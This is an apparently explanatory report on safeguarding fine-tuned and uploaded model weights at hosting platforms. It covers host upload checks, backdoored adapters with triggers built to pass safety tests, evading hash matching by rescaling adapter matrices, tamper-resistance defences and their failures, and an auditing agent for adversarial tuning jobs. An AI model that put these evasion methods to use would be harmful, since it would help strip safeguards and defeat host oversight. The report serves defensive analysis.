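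*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the total count of numbers in A and B as *r* × (rows + columns). A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, while its adapter at rank 16 has 16 × 8,192 = 131,072, or 0.78% as many. According to Stanford RCpedia, an adapter for a whole model is typically a few hundred megabytes.

An adapter's size is a poor guide to how much it can change a model's behaviour. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method of that name, reports that it could cut the number of trainable weights in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000. In the paper's tests on GPT-3 and three smaller models, the method matched or outperformed full fine-tuning.

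A host can run an adapter in two ways. It can merge the adapter by calculating W′ once and storing the result, which gives each customer a complete model that needs its own memory. Or it can keep the adapter separate and add the correction while the model runs. For an input *x*, the calculation is

$$W'x = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$$

Most of the computation is in Wx, which uses the same matrix for every customer, so the host can process many customers' requests in one batch and then add each customer's own correction. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a web application that served 25 tuned versions of Mistral-7B to thousands of users from a single A100 GPU. Its software fetched an adapter from storage when a request for it arrived and moved idle ones out of the GPU's memory. *S-LoRA* (2023) reports a system that could serve thousands of adapters from one machine.

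Storage is cheap enough for a host to keep large collections of adapters. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) gives an example in which 500 adapters of two gigabytes each take up one terabyte. Testing them costs far more, because a safety test of the shared base model reveals little about any of the adapters, so the host would have to test all 500. With 1,000 prompts each, that means generating and grading half a million answers. Because each adapter is a separate file, a host that finds a harmful one can remove it and leave the other customers' models running.

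### What hosts check when weights arrive

An uploaded adapter consists of the small matrices and a short configuration file, neither of which lists the training examples. If a host rejected a customer's dataset, the customer could train the adapter on a rented GPU and upload it to the same host. OpenAI's customers can't do this because they can submit only examples, and they don't have the GPT-4.1 weights they would need to train an adapter for it themselves.

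As of November 2026, Together AI accepts adapters from the customer's machine, cloud storage or Hugging Face. It checks that the weights are in the safetensors format and that the adapter fits its base model. It checks complete models in much the same way. They must have the same architecture (the arrangement of layers and matrices) as a model Together AI already supports, but customers can change the weights.

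Fireworks AI accepts adapters of rank 4 to 64, as well as complete models. Before a customer can deploy an upload, it confirms that every file arrived intact and reads the configuration to find details such as the architecture and numerical precision. As of May 2026, Fireworks AI's *Validate Model Upload* lists options for customers to skip the checks on the configuration, the tokenizer and the names of the model's parameters.

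When a customer deploys an uploaded model that handles images, Fireworks AI also runs a sample image through it to catch missing or mismatched files. Because this happens before the model goes into service, Fireworks AI could also send it a set of harmful prompts at that point.

Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import lets customers import models based on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and several other designs, according to AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* as of August 2026. A text model's weights must be under 200 gigabytes. AWS tells customers to make sure they comply with the model's licence, but doesn't describe checking this itself. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import now supports OpenAI GPT OSS models* (2025) announced support for customised versions of gpt-oss in November 2025.

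Hugging Face scans every file in a repository for malware each time someone changes the contents, and warns users if it finds an unsafe one, according to its *Malware Scanning* as of July 2026. It also shows the results of a scan by JFrog, a security company, according to its *Third-party scanner*. By December 2024, Hugging Face had added another scan from Protect AI. These scans cover files stored on its site. It is unclear whether Inference Endpoints, its paid service for running models, makes further checks.

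Malware scanners look for harmful code in a model's files and don't test whether the model gives harmful answers. Pickle, an older format for saving models, can include instructions that run on the computer that opens the file. A host protects its own machines by requiring safetensors files, which, as JFrog notes, can't do this. But a model tuned to write malware on request would pass the scan, because the file contains only numbers.

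| Host | File format | Malware | Architecture | Licence | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI (Nov 2026) | Safetensors only | No scan found | Must match a supported model | Customer responsible | No test found |
| Fireworks AI (Nov 2026) | Safetensors or .bin | No scan found | Must be supported; customer can skip some checks | No check found | Sample image for some models; no harm test found |
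| Amazon Bedrock (Aug 2026) | Safetensors | No scan found | Must be on a list | Customer responsible | No test found |
| Hugging Face (July 2026) | Unclear | Scans every file | Unclear | Unclear | No test found |

Cloudflare, which runs models across its own network, also accepts adapters. As of February 2026, its *Using LoRA adapters* lists maximums of rank 32, 300 megabytes per file and 100 adapters per account. Like most of the checks in the table, these limits ensure that the upload will run.

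Hosts appear to leave safety testing to the customer. Microsoft tells customers that safety testing is up to them for models deployed through Fireworks AI, and as of April 2026 it gave the same warning about open models from Hugging Face.

Uploads can also make data screening less effective in later jobs. Fireworks AI lets customers fine-tune a complete model they have uploaded if they give the address of the corresponding model on Hugging Face. Someone could upload a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, then tune it on ordinary customer-service conversations, and even the strictest screen would find nothing wrong with the training file.

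### What a host could check

The most direct check is to load the model and send it harmful requests, as OpenAI and Microsoft do with closed models tuned on their services. This should easily catch a crude attack. For example, 20 of Qi and colleagues' test instructions would almost certainly have exposed the Llama-2 model they tuned on 50 harmful examples.

A customer who expects such a test can train the model to pass it, for example by adding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The model might refuse every test prompt but answer anything when the user adds a nonsense word. A random string of ten lower-case letters has about 141 trillion possibilities, so the host has essentially no chance of finding such a trigger by luck. A general test can also miss a model tuned for one narrow kind of harm that the test prompts don't cover.

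A cheaper check is to compare each upload with models already known to lack refusals. When a customer imports a model from Hugging Face, the host has the repository's name and could look it up on a list. For other uploads, it could calculate a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. False alarms would be extremely rare, but evasion would be easy. For any invertible *r* by *r* matrix M,

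$$(BM^{-1})(MA) = BA$$

A customer could therefore change every number in both halves of an adapter, which would also change its hash, without changing what the tuned model does except for tiny rounding errors. The host could detect this by comparing the products BA instead of the files. If the customer then added a little noise or trained for a few more steps, the host would have to look for close matches as well as exact ones. A list of reported models would not help the host detect one that nobody had reported.

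To judge an unfamiliar model without running it, a host could analyse the change in its weights. An adapter contains this change already. For a complete model, the host can subtract the base model's weights from the uploaded ones, if it knows which base model the customer used. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits the change into simpler pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^T$$

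Each piece responds to one pattern, *v*, in the layer's input and pushes the output in one direction, *u*. The number σ is the piece's strength, and the strongest piece comes first.

A backdoor often links one trigger to one response, which should concentrate the change in fewer pieces. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built on this idea. The detector takes five measurements from each of four matrices in a single layer, including the strongest piece's share of the total, σ₁ / Σσ. A simple classifier was trained on the resulting 20 numbers. The study used 400 harmless adapters and 100 with backdoors, and the triggers were the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:".

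The researchers then tried the detector on 50 harmless and 50 backdoored adapters it hadn't seen. It classified all 100 correctly for each of three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. All these adapters had rank 16, which is within Fireworks AI's and Cloudflare's limits.

The detector correctly classified all 50 harmless adapters, but a detector that wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless adapters would do the same about one time in 20. With a 5.8% error rate, a host that received 10,000 harmless adapters would wrongly flag about 580. The backdoored test adapters used the same two triggers as the training set, and the researchers assumed that the attacker did not try to fool the detector. They also needed a separate detector for each model family.

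*PEFTGuard* (2024) describes an earlier detector that may cope better with determined attackers. It reports that the detector withstood several attempts to evade it and worked on types of adapter and attack missing from its training data. But Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite other studies in which backdoors were harder to find in the weights. More fundamentally, both detectors look for backdoors. An adapter that openly removes a model's refusals has no trigger, and neither study establishes that it would leave the same trace.

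Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used the weight change to monitor a model while it runs. They took the 20 strongest directions of change from each of two matrices in every layer, and recorded the range of the model's internal activity along each direction during ordinary conversations. Their software flags a prompt if any token takes the model outside that range. In nine tests with backdoored models, it caught 93% to 100% of the prompts that contained a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones.

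The results were less consistent for broader changes. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested three models that other researchers had trained to suppress material such as facts about Harry Potter or hazardous biology. The software detected between 36% and 95% of prompts on those topics. Removing refusals across many subjects may be more like these changes than like a single trigger, so a host probably shouldn't count on the higher figures.

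The method also works best when the host has the base model's weights. Without them, its success ranged from perfect on some models to almost random on others. This would be a problem on Bedrock, where customers can import models they trained from scratch, which have no base model to compare them with.

A host can't reasonably test a model for some kinds of illegal content by asking it to produce that content. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) proposes a way to screen image-model adapters for child sexual abuse material without generating any images. The method uses the direction *u*₁ from the strongest component of the weight change, which tends to reveal the subject of the training images. The researchers report that it still works after someone adds noise to the adapter or rescales it, and that it can recover a subject hidden behind a trigger. They recommend it as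 one layer of moderation and hope other organisations will test it in more realistic settings.

A filter on the model's answers can catch some of what these checks miss. If a user activates a backdoor and the model explains how to build a weapon, the filter can block the explanation without detecting the trigger. AWS lets customers use Bedrock Guardrails with imported models, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import*, but the filter is optional there too.

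A host with thousands of uploads would probably need to combine several checks. It could compare every upload with known models and analyse how its weights have changed, since neither requires running the model. It could reserve the slower behaviour tests for models that looked suspicious or attracted a lot of use.

### What a download takes out of the host's control

A host that tunes a model itself may have the only copy until the customer downloads one, but it never has the only copy of a model the customer uploaded.

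At least two specialist platforms make it easy for customers to download the weights they have tuned. As of November 2026, Together AI lets customers who trained an adapter download it alone or merged into a complete model. They can also choose a checkpoint from partway through the job. Tinker customers can export a checkpoint with one command and get a temporary download link for each file, according to Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints*. Another command sends the checkpoint straight to Hugging Face, where it stays private unless the customer makes it public. Baseten's Loops also has a download command. It is unclear whether Fireworks AI and Amazon Bedrock let customers download models tuned on their services.

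Once a customer runs the downloaded model elsewhere, its prompts and answers no longer pass through the host's machines, so the host can't filter or log them. Suspending the customer's account doesn't affect the file. Tinker's download links expire, and customers can set an expiry date for a stored checkpoint. Those limits apply only to the links and to the copies on Thinking Machines' servers, so a file already downloaded keeps working.

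Sharing within a platform is easier to reverse. Tinker customers can publish a checkpoint for other Tinker users to load, and Fireworks AI customers can list a model in its public catalogue. The host could withdraw a shared model from everyone as long as it runs only on the host's machines.

An adapter can't run without its base model. If the adapter for a tuned GPT-4.1 leaked, whoever had it would still need GPT-4.1's private weights, but a customer who downloads an adapter for a Qwen model can get the base model's weights from Hugging Face.

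Customers can also spread a project across several companies. Someone could tune a Qwen model on Thinking Machines' Tinker, upload the adapter to Hugging Face and import it into Together AI, if Together AI supported the base model. Thinking Machines would have processed the training data, Hugging Face would have scanned the files for malware, and Together AI would have checked that the adapter was compatible with the base model. If Thinking Machines later decided that the data was harmful and closed the account, the model would keep running at Together AI until someone there found out.

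## Defences that need control of the base model's training

A safeguard built into the base model's weights would go wherever the weights go, including to a rented GPU where no host's checks apply. The developer has to add it before releasing the model, so a host that only downloaded the model has fewer defences available.

### Who can apply each defence

Hossain and colleagues sort defences against harmful tuning into three groups by when they act. Alignment-stage defences strengthen the base model before anyone can tune it. Fine-tuning-stage defences change how a customer's job runs, for example by adding safety examples to the data. Post-tuning defences repair the finished model by training refusals back in or by editing the weights that tuning damaged.

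OpenAI can use all three groups of defences, because it trains the base model, runs the fine-tuning job and keeps the tuned model. When Together AI tunes a Qwen model, Alibaba has already finished training it, so Together AI is mostly limited to the second and third groups. It could harden its own copy of Qwen first, since some alignment-stage methods start from a finished model. But customers would get a different and probably weaker model than the one they asked for, and they could still download the original from Hugging Face.

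| Defence | Closed-model vendor | Host that did not train the model | Effect on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the pretraining data | Yes | No | Lasts until someone teaches the missing knowledge |
| Train the base model to resist tuning | Yes | Only on its own copy | Lasts until tuning defeats it |
| Add safety examples or limit changes to the weights during the job | Yes | Yes, if it runs the training loop | Lasts until someone tunes the copy again |
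| Repair the tuned model afterwards | Yes | Yes, before the customer downloads it | Lasts until someone tunes the copy again |

A host also depends on the developer to supply a safe base model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, warns that a model may already contain a backdoor before fine-tuning begins. A vendor that trained the model itself at least knows how it was trained.

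### Filtering hazardous documents out of the training data

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of its training. If the pretraining text contains nothing about a subject, the model should know little about it. Someone who wants to misuse the model then has to teach it the subject, which should take far more data than training it to stop refusing.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea on biology related to biological weapons. Their full filter worked as follows:

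1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the hazardous subjects.
2. Software searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of pretraining documents contained fewer than two and passed without further review.
3. A small classifier examined the remaining documents and kept those it judged harmless, such as ordinary biology.

The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. For most of the training, they dropped every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the total, without using the classifier. One version used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, which kept some useful science that the simpler rule would have dropped.

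The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that would be useful for biological weapons but is harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, when random guessing should score 25%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer without being shown the others. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

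The researchers next tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the hazardous documents for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much tuning as models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. Tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but restored none of the hazardous knowledge to the filtered models. A host that offered a filtered model would therefore have less reason to worry about customers accidentally weakening this safeguard.

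O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 fine-tuning steps a large obstacle in itself, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were also weaker than other open models of the same size and weren't trained as chatbots, so the results may not carry over to a modern assistant.

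### Training a model to withstand tuning

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, whereas Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) starts from a finished model. TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts its weights so that the attacks work less well.

The researchers applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons, one subject at a time. They first gave the model an ordinary safeguard, which pushed its internal representations of hazardous text towards random noise. Then they repeated these steps 750 times:

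1. Fine-tune the current model on hazardous text for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the attacked model predicts hazardous text.
3. Work out how to change the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. Combine that change with one that preserves the model's ordinary abilities, and update the weights.

The aim is to find weights θ that minimise

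$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first part is a loss, averaged over many simulated attacks, that is high when the attacked model still confidently predicts hazardous text. The second part is high when the model gets worse at ordinary text or its internal activity drifts from its starting state. The two λs set the balance between the parts, and for biology and cybersecurity the researchers gave resistance four times the weight of ordinary ability.

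The choice of the first loss mattered a lot. Rewarding the attacked model for being uncertain about the next token worked throughout the attack. When the researchers instead maximised the attacker's own training loss, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered.

The researchers then ran up to 26 tuning attacks on the resulting model, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with random guessing at 25%. RMU is an earlier method that also scrambles representations of hazardous text but doesn't train against attacks. The last column covers general-knowledge questions on unrelated subjects.

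| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | RMU after attacks | Other subjects, undefended and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemical | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cyber | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

Fine-tuning restored almost everything that RMU had suppressed but very little of what TAR had suppressed. However, TAR lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for customers who don't ask about weapons.

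TAR did much less to protect refusals. After tuning, attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The TAR model's score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

### What later tests found

The good results for TAR depended heavily on details of the tests. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and a similar defence called RepNoise. For RepNoise, they used its developers' published model, code and data, but ran the attack five times with the tuning examples in different random orders, whereas the original code always used the same order. This change alone made the defence fail. They report that randomness also broke TAR, and that small changes to the training software, the tuning settings or the format of the test prompts could reverse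 a favourable result.

Qi and colleagues quote a claim that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In their revised paper, which cites the re-test, Tamirisa and colleagues claim that it resists only hundreds of steps. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) likewise found that defences built to resist tampering were easy to undo.

TamperBench repeated the exercise on a larger scale, and at least one attack succeeded against each of its 21 models. TAR reduced the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the TAR model answered only about 18% of questions correctly on a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. TamperBench measures refusals, where TAR was already weak in its developers'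 own tests, so these results are less informative about TAR's effect on weapons knowledge.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven alignment-stage defences into three models, instead of relying on models other researchers had published. Four of the seven barely changed the average harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B after malicious tuning. Two others damaged the Llama models so badly that the models failed most of the knowledge test, yet attackers could still get harmful answers from them. The seventh, TAR, helped slightly on one model and not on the other two. In initial trials, larger models were no safer. Tuning Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 64 harmful examples raised its harmfulness score to 0.93.

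A defence called Booster did better against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After the researchers adjusted its settings, Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. This is more encouraging for companies that run tuning jobs, because the attack resembles a customer hiding a few harmful examples in an ordinary file. If a vendor screens out openly harmful files and limits the length of jobs, a hardened base model might withstand some of the attacks that get through. The same defences failed when the attacker could use unlimited harmful data, which is always possible with downloaded weights.

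Unlike TamperBench, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested filtering. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to about a billion parameters. The filter removed the documents most related to medicine, up to 20% of the training text. To undo the filtering, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For the largest model, this took only about 100,000 tokens.

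That looks very different from the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Predicting the next word of a medical paper depends partly on style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly, whereas answering a specialist question requires knowing the particular fact. The models in *DETER* were also much smaller. Still, the result is a reason not to treat *Deep Ignorance*'s figure as a general measure of how long filtering's effect lasts.

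Glarou and Jaggi got better results by adding active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens of medical text to catch up, roughly 20 times as many as with filtering alone. General performance barely changed, though the model lost some knowledge of biology, the closest subject. The advantage over filtering grew with model size, which is promising if it continues. But 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain that model, and they haven't shown that the method works on a model large enough to be dangerous.

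### Adding safety training to the customer's job

A host can't use these pretraining methods on someone else's model, but it can change the customer's fine-tuning job. The simplest change is to mix refusal examples into the customer's data, so that training strengthens refusals while it teaches the new task.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternate between the two kinds of data. The service trains for some steps on its own safety examples, then for some on the customer's examples, and repeats. They found that this reduced the harm done by bad examples in the customer's file. But when the service spent too few steps on safety, training became unstable and the safety benefit shrank. They fixed this with a proximal term, a penalty for moving the weights too far in either phase. With the usual squared-distance form of the penalty, one round is

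$$\tilde{w}_{t+1} = \arg\min_w\ f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2$$

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w\ h(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - \tilde{w}_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

*w* stands for the model's weights, *f* is the loss on the safety examples and *h* is the loss on the customer's examples. In the first line, training starts from the current weights and improves safety while staying close to them. In the second, it starts from that safer model and learns the customer's task while staying close to the safer model's weights. In practice, the software takes a limited number of gradient steps in each phase rather than finding the exact minimum.

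The constant ρ controls how far is too far. At the minimum in the second line, the pull of the customer's data exactly balances the penalty, so

$$w_{t+1} - \tilde{w}_{t+1} = -\frac{1}{\rho}\nabla h(w_{t+1})$$

Doubling ρ halves the distance the weights can move for a given pull from the customer's data. A very large ρ would protect the refusals but stop the customer's model from learning much.

Huang and colleagues report that, on four ordinary tuning tasks, *Lisa* made the tuned models significantly safer while keeping their accuracy on the customer's task. But running one safety step for every customer step of the same size roughly doubles the computing power the job needs, and either the host or the customer has to pay for it.

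Other methods are more selective about what they protect. Qi and colleagues found that refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. They propose a training loss that limits how much those tokens can change but lets the customer's data change the rest of the answer more freely.

### When the customer writes the loop

Methods like *Lisa* assume that the company running the fine-tuning job controls the training procedure. *Antibody* (2026), which combines a hardened base model with protection during tuning, assumes that the service provider has full control over the process. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) assumes that an attacker can submit any dataset but can't change the loss function or how the software updates the weights.

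These assumptions fit OpenAI's service and the basic file-upload jobs at Together AI, but not Tinker, where an attacker could write a training loop that leaves out the safety examples and the penalty.

Thinking Machines calculates every update, so it could add a safety step between the customer's steps, or pull the weights back towards the base model after each update. But hidden changes would break the company's promise that Tinker carries out the customer's computation exactly, and a researcher comparing two training methods would get misleading results. A determined customer could also train for longer to overcome the pull, or download a checkpoint and continue training it elsewhere.

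Safety mixing would still be useful on Tinker as an option. A company that tunes a customer-service model probably doesn't want it to lose its refusals, and might switch on a setting that prevents this. A host that trains on uploaded files could make the setting the default and let customers turn it off if they have a reason to. None of the specialist platforms' product pages mentions such a setting.

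A host can repair a model after tuning without controlling the training loop, because it only needs the finished weights. On Tinker, this has the same weakness as a safety test at the end of a job, because customers can use the model before it is repaired. They could also tune the repaired copy again.

### What filtering leaves within reach

Filtering has been the most durable of these defences in tests so far, but it works by limiting a model's knowledge, so it does little against the many kinds of misuse that need no special knowledge. A developer couldn't remove everything a model needs to write a phishing email without also removing most of what it needs to write to a client.

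Filtering doesn't reliably make models refuse, either. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, whose training data had been filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that they didn't consistently resist tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering can remove a technical fact because it may appear in only a few documents, but that a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text.

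Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and make a similar distinction. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science and engineering, and less well for attitudes or very narrow topics. Nobody yet knows how well it would work for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. They also cite a study in which one form of filtering had no useful effect on gpt-oss, so the details of the filter probably matter a lot. Outsiders can rarely check those details, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed.

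Hazardous text is also hard to separate from harmless text. Most leading developers do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), but unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise useful documents. Document filtering must either discard the useful text or keep the unwanted passage, whereas token filtering can remove only the passage. When Glarou and Jaggi tested token filtering on their largest model, it took about twice as much tuning to undo as document filtering, but far less than their own method.

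A user can also put the missing knowledge back, for example by tuning the model on it. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms out of its training data. Other researchers later tuned Evo 2 on such genomes and improved some of the abilities the developers had tried to withhold, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The paper adds that the experiment can't show how much of the lost ability came back, because nobody knows how good an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been.

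An attacker can also get around data filtering by giving the model the documents while it runs. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract, which suggests that filtering and circuit breaking work better together. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text.

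This weakness may matter less than it seems because, as the researchers point out, someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help. The model would help more if it could combine many papers or explain them to a beginner, but the multiple-choice questions didn't test that.

A closed-model vendor could train a model on filtered data, keep the hazardous documents in a separate database, and let the model consult them only for trusted customers such as vaccine researchers. A developer of open weights can't restrict access this way, because it doesn't control what other people put in the prompt.

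Filtering could also make a host's other checks more effective. The ten or so examples that can remove a model's refusals are easy to hide in a large file, but teaching a filtered model a dangerous branch of virology would probably take many technical documents. A host that checked the fine-tuning data would be much more likely to notice them. The host would still have to decide whether the customer was a legitimate laboratory.

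### Thinking Machines as developer and host

Because Thinking Machines develops and hosts Inkling, it could in principle use all three groups of defences. When a Tinker customer chooses Qwen, Thinking Machines can use only the last two, like Together AI. Google and Alibaba also publish open-weight models and run clouds, so they have similar options for their own models.

In its essay on open weights, Thinking Machines takes a strong interest in filtering. It argues that much of biology depends on specific findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, that a model has to read somewhere because it can't easily deduce them. A developer might therefore be able to withhold these findings without making the model less useful for other work. The company says filtering could fail if a capable model worked out the missing facts itself, or if the dangerous knowledge were too mixed up with ordinary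 science to separate. It calls filtering a research question and doesn't claim to have filtered Inkling's training data.

The essay also suggests offering a powerful new model through hosted tuning for a while before releasing its weights. During that period Thinking Machines would have the same control as a closed-model vendor. It could filter the pretraining data, harden the model, and watch how customers tried to get around both measures. It would also have to stop customers from downloading complete tuned models, which contain the base model's weights. Adapters would be safer to hand out, but they would work outside the platform as soon as the company published the base model.

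## What a hosting platform can observe and report

A host that can't harden the base model can still look for signs of misuse in the jobs it runs. Each fine-tuning job leaves records of who ordered it, what went into it and what came out. Together, these records can reveal a harmful job that the training file alone would not, but only if the host keeps them long enough to use them.

### The traces of a job

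A host normally collects an email address and a payment method when someone opens an account, and it records an IP address at each login. These details reveal little about the purpose of a fine-tuning job, but they can connect one job to another. If a host rejects a dataset and someone uses the same card to pay for a new account an hour later, the host can link the two accounts.

The training data is usually the best evidence of what a customer wants. The training settings are weaker evidence, since most harmful jobs could use the same base model and number of epochs as harmless ones. On Tinker, though, an unusual loss function can be a warning sign.

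Customers also tend to try out a tuned model before relying on it. Someone who has just removed a model's refusals will probably ask it something it used to refuse, and the host's machines process both the question and the answer. Later traffic shows whether the customer uses the model for harm. The host can also test the tuned model at any time until the customer deletes it.

The table shows what a host can normally see or keep. Contracts vary, so individual services may differ.

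| Trace | Managed tuning | No-retention terms | Dedicated deployment | Rented GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Training data | Available until deleted | Depends on the service | Only if the host also ran the tuning | On the customer's virtual machine |
| Settings | Available | Usually available | Only if the host also ran the tuning | On the customer's virtual machine |
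| Test prompts and later traffic | Visible while the host runs the model | Visible in passing, but not stored | Visible in passing; storage depends on the contract | Not normally visible |
| Tuned model | Available until deleted | Usually available until deleted | Available while deployed | On the customer's virtual machine |

Fireworks AI still logs token counts under no-retention terms. These counts might show that a customer sent 40,000 short requests overnight, but not what the requests were about.

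A dedicated deployment reserves machines for one customer. The host still operates them, so it could filter the traffic, but customers who pay for reserved machines may expect more privacy.

A cloud company that rents out a GPU knows who is paying, which machine they chose and how long they used it. It might be able to inspect the disk, but customers would rightly object if it did so routinely. A GPU running at full load for three hours looks much the same from outside whether it is training a customer-service model or one that writes malware. When a customer downloads a model and runs it elsewhere, the platform that hosted it sees none of this.

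### An agent that audits tuning jobs

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested how well an automated investigator could detect harmful jobs by combining these traces. Their auditing agent was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, that could use software tools and decide for itself what to examine next. It had up to six tools, with which it could:

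- read individual examples in the training file
- get a summary of suspicious examples from the whole file, written by another model
- put the same question to the base model and the tuned model
- run a fixed test of 330 harmful instructions, the set from Qi and colleagues' 2023 study
- run that test again after adapting the instructions to patterns in the training file
- write and run Python code

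At the end, the agent gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. A company using the agent would choose a cut-off and hold back any model that scored at or above it.

The researchers fine-tuned 13 models through OpenAI's service. Eight were adversarial, based on attacks from earlier research, and five were benign. The benign training data included ordinary instructions, facts about proteins and text in Kashmiri. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones per set. The study included more than 1,400 audits in all.

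With all six tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the adversarial cases (about 90 of 160) at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table compares this result with those for smaller sets of tools, at cut-offs that allowed false alarms in 1% or 5% of benign audits.

| What the agent could use | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Fixed test of harmful instructions | 19.4% | 29.4% |
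| Training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training examples and questions to both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| All six tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The training data helped the agent most because a harmful model can refuse every request in a standard test and still comply with requests that resemble its training data. An agent that has read the data can write similar requests.

The fixed test is the closest of these tools to the evaluations that OpenAI and Microsoft run after training. All eight adversarial models had got past OpenAI's existing defences, and five of them were versions of GPT-4.1, the family in OpenAI's current tuning guide. Some of the gaps that Qi and colleagues found in 2023 therefore remained in 2025. The result doesn't measure how often OpenAI's checks fail, because Egler and colleagues chose attacks that were hard to detect.

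### Where the agent failed

The agent missed more than 40% of the adversarial cases even at its best. It detected each of the eight models at least once, but did worst on one whose training data barely revealed its purpose. It could also miss a small number of bad examples in a large file unless it had the summary tool.

The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five models. Even if those audits were independent, an agent with a true false-alarm rate of 4% would raise at most one false alarm in 100 audits about 9% of the time. The researchers also set the cut-off using the same audits on which they measured the result, which tends to make a detector look more accurate than it is.

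Removing Python from the agent's tools also cut its detection rate from 56.2% to 4.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate, but barely changed it at 5%. A few benign audits probably received very high scores, which raised the cut-off. If a company blocked models based on this score, its decisions would therefore depend heavily on how the agent scored a few unusual but harmless jobs.

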